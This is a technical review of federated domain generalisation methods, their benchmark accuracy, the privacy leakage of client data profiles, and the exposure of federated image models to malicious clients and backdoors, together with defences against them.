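Federated domain generalisation aims to train a global model that works on a domain absent from training. A domain is a recognisable source or style of data. PACS, a common test set, has 9,991 images in four styles: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. In a leave-one-domain-out test, the training clients hold three of the styles and researchers test the model on the fourth. They repeat this for each style and average the four accuracies. They also run this test on OfficeHome and on DomainNet, which has six domains.

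Many methods try to learn features that do not depend on the domain. This is harder without pooled data, because no one can compare images from different clients directly. Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion*, have the server make artificial features to compare instead:

1. Each client trains a model on its own data and sends the server only the classifier head and the normalisation layer before it.
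2. The server starts with vectors of random noise. It adjusts them until the head assigns them to chosen classes and their means and variances match those stored in the normalisation layer. This "latent space inversion" produces 200 artificial feature vectors per client.
3. The server uses these vectors to train a translator, a network that turns one client's features into features typical of another client while keeping the class.
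4. The clients download the translator and train again, with a penalty on the distance between an image's features and their translation. If translation changes nothing, the features no longer reveal which client the image came from.
5. In each round, the server gives more say to the weights that most affect a client's outputs.

The penalty can remove only the differences found among the training clients. If the training hospitals differ only in scanner strength, the model may learn to ignore scanner strength and still fail when a new hospital prepares its patients differently.

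*FedUDG* (Ren, Gan and Yu, 2026) adds clients that have images but no labels. As with test-time adaptation, a model that learns from its own predictions can become more confident in its mistakes. FedUDG tries to prevent this by giving the model a second way to classify an image, by comparing its features with one "anchor" vector per class. Only labelled clients can change the anchors.

The unlabelled clients join after ten rounds of training on labelled clients alone. A slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher, makes three predictions for each image. It classifies two lightly altered versions with the ordinary classifier, and one of them again with the anchors. An image receives an artificial label only if all three predictions are for the same class with at least 80 per cent confidence and their probabilities are similar. The model learns to predict this label for a heavily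 altered version of the image. It also learns to match the teacher's features for every image, including those without an artificial label. When the server averages the models, the unlabelled clients together get at most half the weight.

In the last five rounds, 91.1 per cent of the artificial labels were correct, compared with 89.7 per cent under a simpler rule that used only the classifier's confidence. The improvement may be small because the anchors use the same features as the classifier, so both can make the same mistake.

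The table gives average percentage accuracies on the held-out domains. The "reduced version" of latent space inversion leaves out the translation penalty and the special averaging, and the reduced version of FedUDG leaves out the unlabelled clients.

| Method | Dataset | FedAvg | Reduced version | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent space inversion | PACS | 82.3 | 86.8 | 88.2 |
| Latent space inversion | OfficeHome | 69.0 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
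| Latent space inversion | DomainNet | 57.3 | not reported | 64.2 |
| FedUDG | PACS | 82.2 | 83.1 | 86.6 |

On PACS, Palakkadavath and colleagues' latent space inversion beats FedAvg by 5.9 points, but it already leads by 4.5 points without its two new components. That reduced version works much like FedAvg, so most of the lead probably comes from differences in the network or the training settings.

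FedUDG gains 3.4 points from its unlabelled clients, but those clients held images in six DomainNet styles, including sketches, paintings and real photos. When PACS sketches were the held-out domain, the federation still trained on unlabelled sketches from DomainNet. The gain was smallest, at 2.2 points, for cartoons, the only PACS style without a direct counterpart in DomainNet, though clip art comes close.

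In a stricter test on a seven-class subset of DomainNet, no client had data in the target style. FedUDG beat the best domain generalisation method by only 0.3 to 0.9 points, even though that method could not use the two thirds of clients that had no labels.

### How much of the gain survives?

*Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* (Bai, Bagchi and Inouye, 2023) tested 14 methods on seven datasets, mostly with 100 clients. The benchmark is older than the two methods above, but it gives a more independent view of the field than papers that introduce a method. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, when clients' domains overlapped as little as possible. FedDG, FedADG and FedSR are domain generalisation methods.

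| Dataset | What changes at test time | FedAvg | Agnostic | FedDG | FedADG | FedSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Image style | 95 | 91 | 94 | 94 | 54 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 95 | 93 | 87 | 93 | 93 |
| IWildCam | Location of wildlife camera | 20 | 3 | 17 | 16 | 9 |
| CelebA | Mix of groups of faces | 45 | 83 | 46 | 60 | 38 |
| CivilComments | Mix of groups of comments | 33 | 44 | – | – | 32 |

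FedAvg, here with an adaptive optimiser, had the highest score on all three datasets with new domains. Bai and colleagues recommend including it in every future comparison. The PACS scores come from training on only two styles, so they cannot be compared with the four-way averages above.

The agnostic method did well where its guarantee applies. It beat FedAvg by 38 points on CelebA and 11 on CivilComments, where the test groups also occur in training. On IWildCam, where the test cameras are in new places, it scored 3 per cent. It scored 26 per cent when every client held a similar mix of cameras, so the failure seems to come from concentrating on whichever clients are hardest.

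*FedCCRL* (2024) and *FedAlign* (2025) also report that most earlier domain generalisation methods performed inconsistently across datasets and sometimes did worse than FedAvg. Published scores can be hard to reproduce. When Palakkadavath and colleagues ran the published code of a rival method, gPerXAN, it reached 80.7 per cent on PACS instead of the reported 87.9, and 57.5 on OfficeHome instead of 71.0. The reported OfficeHome score is higher than that of latent space inversion.

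FedAvg's score on PACS is 76.9 per cent in *FedCCRL* and 82.3 in Palakkadavath and colleagues' main table, while their reduced version reaches 86.8. This range partly reflects different networks and numbers of clients, but it is wider than the lead of either new method. The best available estimates of what the new components add on PACS therefore come from comparisons within each paper, which give 1.4 points for latent space inversion and 3.4 for FedUDG's unlabelled clients.

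Many tests also use only one client per domain, so a PACS model may have just three training clients. In one of Bai and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on new domains fell from about 90 per cent to as low as 10 per cent as the number of clients rose from 1 to 200. FedUDG's accuracy fell much less, by 2.3 points, when Ren and colleagues went from 9 clients to 36 with uneven classes.

### What do pretrained encoders contribute?

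An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into features. Both new methods start from encoders pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CLIP's encoder was pretrained on a much broader range of captioned images, and this seems to help more than most federated methods do.

According to *Beyond Domain-Level Adaptation* (2026), CLIP averaged about 82 per cent accuracy on OfficeHome without federated training. Latent space inversion, which uses a smaller ImageNet encoder, reached 70.3 per cent. On 100 DomainNet classes, CLIP averaged 59 per cent, ranging from 83 on its best domain to 14 on its worst, which is probably Quickdraw, a set of rough drawings.

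*Multi-Modal Style Transfer-based Prompt Tuning for Efficient Federated Domain Generalization* (2026) compares federated methods with and without CLIP prompts. On PACS, FedAvg had an average accuracy of 78.5 per cent, and the best conventional domain generalisation method reached 84.3 per cent. PromptFL, which trains a shared prompt and leaves CLIP unchanged, reached 92.7 per cent, and the paper's own method, FaST-PT, reached 98.2 per cent.

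It is unclear how much of the increase from 78.5 to 92.7 comes from the encoder. The paper states that all methods used the same pretrained encoder, but also describes FedAvg as training a model from scratch. If FedAvg did start from CLIP, retraining all 305 million weights on three styles may have damaged features that were already good, which would be a reason to train less of the network.

CLIP also changes what a leave-one-domain-out test measures, because it has almost certainly trained on sketches even if the federation never has. The low score on one DomainNet domain suggests that accuracy can fall when images are unlike most of CLIP's pretraining data. Hospitals with unusual scanners can't assume that a general encoder has learned from images like theirs.

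### One model or many?

A global model needs no assignment step, so a clinic can use it from its first patient and can't be assigned the wrong model. The server maintains only one model.

The trade-off is that no client gets a specialised model, which matters most when hospitals label the same scan differently. Leave-one-domain-out tests don't measure this drawback because they use the same labelling rule in every domain, so a sketch of a dog is still labelled "dog".

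There is no direct comparison of the two approaches on unseen clients. When Li et al. varied the unseen rate, they compared FEROMA only with FedAvg. Neither Palakkadavath et al. nor Ren et al. included a method that assigns models by profile.

FaST-PT combines the two approaches. All clients share CLIP and one global prompt, but each training client also learns its own small prompt. For each test image, a classifier estimates which training domains the image resembles, and the method blends the clients' prompts accordingly. On PACS, the global prompt alone reached 92.6 per cent accuracy on a style that no client had held. Blending in the client prompts raised this to 97.1 per cent, even without the method's other main component, which imitates other clients' styles during training.

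Because FaST-PT sets the blend for each image, it needs no batch of test data, and a hospital with two scanners could get a suitable prompt for each scan. But the classifier covers only the training domains and, like FEROMA, would still return a result for an image that resembles none of them.

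## Can profiles leak data or be manipulated?

A profile reveals to the server what a client's data is like as a whole, and the noise FEROMA adds protects individual records less than its stated privacy level suggests. Li and colleagues give that level as 10 for a whole profile, but the standard rule for adding up privacy losses gives 400, and higher numbers mean weaker protection. A dishonest client could also send a harmful model with a normal-looking profile. Most of the damage should be limited to similar clients, but a new client could receive the harmful model without any others averaged in.

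### What a profile tells the server

The server can already learn a lot from model weights. *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (2019) inferred which labels were present and how many clients held them, typically with success rates around 95 per cent, without seeing any single client's update. *Whispers of Data* (2025) describes later attacks that estimate one client's full label proportions, and *Fed-Listing* (2026) extends these attacks to networks trained on graphs. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) explains how an attacker can also infer properties other than labels, by training a classifier to recognise updates from data with a chosen property.

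These attacks usually need extra data or simulated training, but a profile gives the server similar information directly. Its class means reveal roughly how the network represents a hospital's typical cancer scan.

The server can often also work out how common each class is, although the profile doesn't list this. Suppose one of the projected numbers averages 4 for cancers, 0 for healthy scans and 1.2 overall. Then 30 per cent of the scans show cancer, because 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. With ten classes, the overall means and variances, plus the requirement that the proportions add up to 1, give 21 equations. That is normally enough to find the ten unknown proportions, but not enough for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

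Profiles matter most for new clients, which send no weights. The server's only information about such a client is its label-free statistics and the ranges of its latent features.

Li and colleagues point out that infinitely many datasets have the same profile, so nobody can reconstruct the data exactly. But a profile can still expose a patient. If a hospital has only one patient with a rare tumour type, the mean for that class is essentially that patient's own ten projected numbers.

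### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what an observer sees. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness, such as computing a profile and adding noise. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

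This means that swapping one patient's scan for another must not make any result much more or less likely. The term $\delta$ allows for a small chance of failure, and FEROMA sets it to zero. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a result can be at most 2.7 times as likely under one dataset as under the other, so an observer who first considers $D$ and $D'$ equally likely could become at most 73 per cent sure which was used. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limits rise to about 22,000 times and 99.995 per cent. Even a correctly calculated level of 10 therefore guarantees very little in the worst case, though the actual leak may be much smaller.

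FEROMA adds Laplace noise with scale $b = \Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one example can change the statistic. If the statistic is the mean of 300 values with a range of 10, one example can change it by at most 10/300, or 0.033, so at $\varepsilon = 10$ the noise scale is only 0.0033.

Adding noise to a profile protects individual records, but it doesn't hide facts about the client as a whole. The server can still tell that a hospital has an unusual scanner or many cancer patients. Noise strong enough to hide these facts would also make the profile useless for choosing a model.

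### What the noise costs in accuracy

Li and colleagues tested FEROMA on MNIST with different amounts of noise. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the setting where clients differed most.

| $\varepsilon$ | $P(X)$ shift | $P(X\mid Y)$ shift | $P(Y)$ shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.83 ± 13.07 | 67.14 ± 7.73 | 97.72 ± 1.99 |
| 2 | 69.88 ± 11.25 | 77.44 ± 8.28 | 97.21 ± 2.99 |
| 5 | 84.71 ± 1.71 | 86.28 ± 7.10 | 97.21 ± 2.93 |
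| 10 | 85.69 ± 0.43 | 86.96 ± 2.58 | 97.29 ± 3.05 |
| No noise | 85.81 ± 0.36 | 88.29 ± 1.12 | 97.24 ± 2.96 |

At $\varepsilon = 10$, the noise barely affects accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, accuracy under strong feature shift falls by 28 points, to only 3.5 points above FedAvg, which scored 54.3 per cent without profiles in the matching experiment. When clients differ in their labels, the noise does not visibly reduce accuracy, probably because clients with different digits have such different profiles that the noise rarely changes which profile is nearest.

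### Is the whole profile private?

When one example affects several released numbers, the privacy losses add up, a rule known as basic composition. If a client releases two numbers, each with independent noise calibrated to $\varepsilon$, the limits on the two probability ratios multiply to give $e^{\varepsilon} \times e^{\varepsilon} = e^{2\varepsilon}$. Li and colleagues argue that the whole profile is $\varepsilon$-private because every number in it has noise calibrated to $\varepsilon$. But they set the noise for each number separately, and one example affects many numbers at once, so their argument doesn't show that the whole profile is $\varepsilon$-private.

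With ten latent dimensions, each example affects 40 numbers: ten overall means, ten overall variances and 20 numbers for its class. The guarantee for the full profile is therefore 40 × 10 = 400. A new client sends only the 20 label-free numbers, so its guarantee is 200. If the replacement example belongs to a different class, the numbers for both classes change and the guarantee for a full profile is 600.

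These are upper limits, since it may be impossible for a single example to change all the numbers by the maximum at once. But unless that is proven, the guarantee has to assume it can happen. To guarantee a level of 10 across 40 numbers, each number would need a level of 0.25, or 40 times as much noise as in the main experiments. Even the noisiest setting in the table guarantees only 40 for the whole profile, so the experiments don't show how accurate FEROMA would be with a guaranteed level of 10 for the whole profile.

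The noise for the class statistics also looks too small. The published formula divides the range by the client's total number of examples, but a class mean depends only on the examples in that class. If 30 of 300 examples belong to a class, changing one of them can shift the class mean by 10/30, ten times the formula's value. Each of the 20 class numbers then has a privacy loss of 100, and the total rises to 20 × 10 + 20 × 100 = 2,200. Noise with a scale of 0.0033 hides almost nothing about the single patient with a rare tumour.

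Privacy losses also add up over rounds. FEROMA uses profiles in 15 of its 20 rounds, so a hospital that trains on the same archive throughout would go from a loss of 400 in one round to a total of 6,000. In the experiments, clients' data change every round, which may limit how many times the same example adds to the loss.

Clients also send the server the exact smallest and largest value of each latent coordinate, a leak that no amount of noise on the profile can fix. Each of these values comes from one example. If one patient's scan has a value of 7.3 and all the others are below 5, removing that scan is certain to change the reported maximum, so no finite $\varepsilon$ covers this step. The federation could instead agree on fixed bounds in advance and clip any values outside them. Bounds that are too wide would require more noise, and bounds that are too narrow would distort the profiles.

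The noise added to profiles doesn't protect the model weights either. FEROMA gives a new client a model last trained by one other client, so the recipient could look for traces of that client's records. This risk is probably lower with FedAvg, which averages many clients' weights.

### What can a false profile do?

Li and colleagues argue that FEROMA's design limits the harm malicious clients can do, though they don't present it as a defence against them. Clients never see each other's profiles or weights, so an attacker has little information for imitating a target. A profile far from all others gets a negligible weight, and the threshold then removes it. A profile that does match a target affects only the clients near it. Li and colleagues also note that profiles are small enough to encrypt with little overhead. They make these arguments in an appendix that includes no attack experiment.

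An attacker doesn't need to see the target's profile, which weakens the first point. A client with ordinary 1.5-tesla scans can compute a realistic profile from its own data and submit a harmful model with it. FEROMA doesn't check that the model and the profile match. *CARVY-FL* (2026) notes that attackers can add fake clients as well as take over real ones, so a federation with open enrolment would be especially vulnerable.

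Even a client with a negligible weight may still be able to manipulate the result. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) proves that one malicious client can force any weighted average to a value of its choice if it knows the other updates. Suppose the attacker's weight is 3 per cent, the honest clients' value for a parameter is 2.0, and the attacker wants 5.0. It can submit 102, because 0.97 × 2.0 + 0.03 × 102 = 5.0. In practice the attacker would have to estimate the other updates, and a simple limit on the size of submitted values would catch such an extreme one. FEROMA's published algorithm has no such limit. Its optional threshold helps, but without it even a client with a completely opposite profile keeps some influence.

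A copied profile seems to do mostly local damage, but that damage can be severe. For example, a hospital might have two honest neighbours at profile distances of 0.2 and 0.3, and an attacker at 0.1. If the threshold removes all other clients, the attacker supplies 37 per cent of the hospital's next starting model. In FedAvg with 20 equal clients, the attacker would supply 5 per cent of every client's starting model.

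The risk is greatest at test time, when FEROMA assigns the single nearest model without averaging. If the attacker's profile is nearest, the new client receives the harmful model unchanged. If the attacker and four honest clients have equally typical profiles for one kind of data, each is equally likely to be nearest, so about a fifth of new clients with that kind of data would get the attacker's model. These clients have no labels and do no further training, so they are unlikely to notice or repair the problem.

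Testing the stored models on trusted data would catch crude attacks. It would be less effective against a backdoor, which makes a model fail only on inputs with a particular trigger. *CARVY-FL* focuses mainly on backdoors because they leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

### Attacks and defences in related methods

Experiments on clustered learning suggest that grouping clients does not by itself defend against malicious ones. In *EBS-CFL*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2025) made 40 per cent of the clients malicious. In one attack, these clients trained on wrong labels. In the other, called Sine, they produced harmful updates that point in nearly the same direction as honest ones. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. FLTrust is an existing defence for a single global model.

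| Method | Wrong labels, very uneven data | Wrong labels, less uneven | Sine, very uneven data | Sine, less uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 38.8 | 41.8 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
| IFCA | 48.2 | 49.6 | 12.3 | 41.5 |
| FLTrust | 49.5 | 57.9 | 47.3 | 59.6 |
| EBS-CFL | 62.1 | 65.9 | 60.6 | 66.7 |

IFCA, which groups clients by loss, did better than FedAvg against wrong labels in these two settings but worse at an intermediate level of unevenness (37.6 versus 45.4 per cent). It did no better than FedAvg against Sine at any level.

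EBS-CFL adds a check to IFCA's groups. The server trains each group's model on a small, clean public dataset and compares the clients' updates with its own. It discards updates that point the opposite way and gives the rest more weight the more closely they agree. FEROMA could use the same check if the server had trusted data for every kind of client, but such data are least likely to exist for rare kinds. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) also relies on a trusted server with its own data, so it needs only one honest client.

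*Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (Tao, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023) replaces the average within each IFCA group with a median or an average that leaves out extreme values. This requires no trusted data and could work for FEROMA's training if most of the neighbours are honest. It wouldn't protect a new client, which gets only one model, but combining several nearby models robustly at test time would reduce that risk.

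Some results suggest that grouping similar clients can limit the damage from an attack. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (2023) added 50 malicious clients to each of four groups of 50 honest ones. Its clustering method reached high accuracy under two kinds of attack that badly damaged a single global model. But that method compares clients' updates, which can reveal a harmful one. FEROMA compares profiles, and an attacker can send an honest profile with a tampered model.

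*Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2025) contains the closest test of profile-like information. Its method, EMD-CFL, groups clients by the distances between their distributions of latent vectors. In one experiment, a third of the clients had CIFAR-10 images with a small coloured patch that indicated the class, to test whether other clients' models would come to depend on it. When the researchers made the patch misleading, accuracy at the target clients fell from 92.4 to 39.9 per cent with CFL and from 97.6 to 77.7 with IFCA, but only from 97.8 to 97.7 with EMD-CFL, which had put the clients with patches in a separate group. Descriptions of data can therefore isolate contaminated data when clients describe their data truthfully, but the experiment did not test false descriptions.

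EMD-CFL also shares more than FEROMA. Each client sends latent vectors for up to 512 individual examples, after transforming them with a random projection that the clients keep secret from the server. The projection nearly preserves the distances between vectors, so the server can still identify similar examples.

A strict filter against malicious updates may also reject an honest update from a hospital with a rare scanner, removing data that could help similar hospitals later. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) found that every scheme it tested tolerated considerably fewer attacks when clients' data differed. *BoBa* (2024) tries to distinguish honest but unusual clients from malicious ones by inferring each client's data distribution, then looking for backdoors among clients grouped by distribution. Its defence therefore depends on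 the kind of inference that privacy protection tries to prevent.

### Keeping the statistics on the device

In Brännvall's client-conditional model, the statistics never leave the device, so the server needs only ordinary weight updates. Clients can therefore use secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of the updates but no individual one, and can add differential privacy to training in the usual way. The experiments didn't test these design properties, because Brännvall trained on centrally pooled data. FEROMA can't use ordinary secure aggregation this way, because its server needs each client's model separately.

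Without profiles, clients also cannot send false ones. But a harmful update enters the one model that everybody uses, and secure aggregation stops the server from inspecting individual updates. Li, Bao and colleagues try to combine privacy with inspection in EBS-CFL, where clients encode their updates and group identities so that the server can filter and average the updates without reading either. EBS-CFL requires a separate party to distribute the keys, and it uses a fixed number of groups rather than FEROMA's individual weights.

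FEROMA could keep new clients' profiles private by sending them the stored label-free profiles and letting them find the nearest one themselves. A new client would still reveal which profile it chose when it asked for the matching model, unless it downloaded every model. With 20 clients, downloading every model would take about 5 megabytes for the small MNIST network but almost 7 gigabytes for an image model with 86 million parameters. Sharing every profile and model with new clients would also reduce the training clients' privacy.
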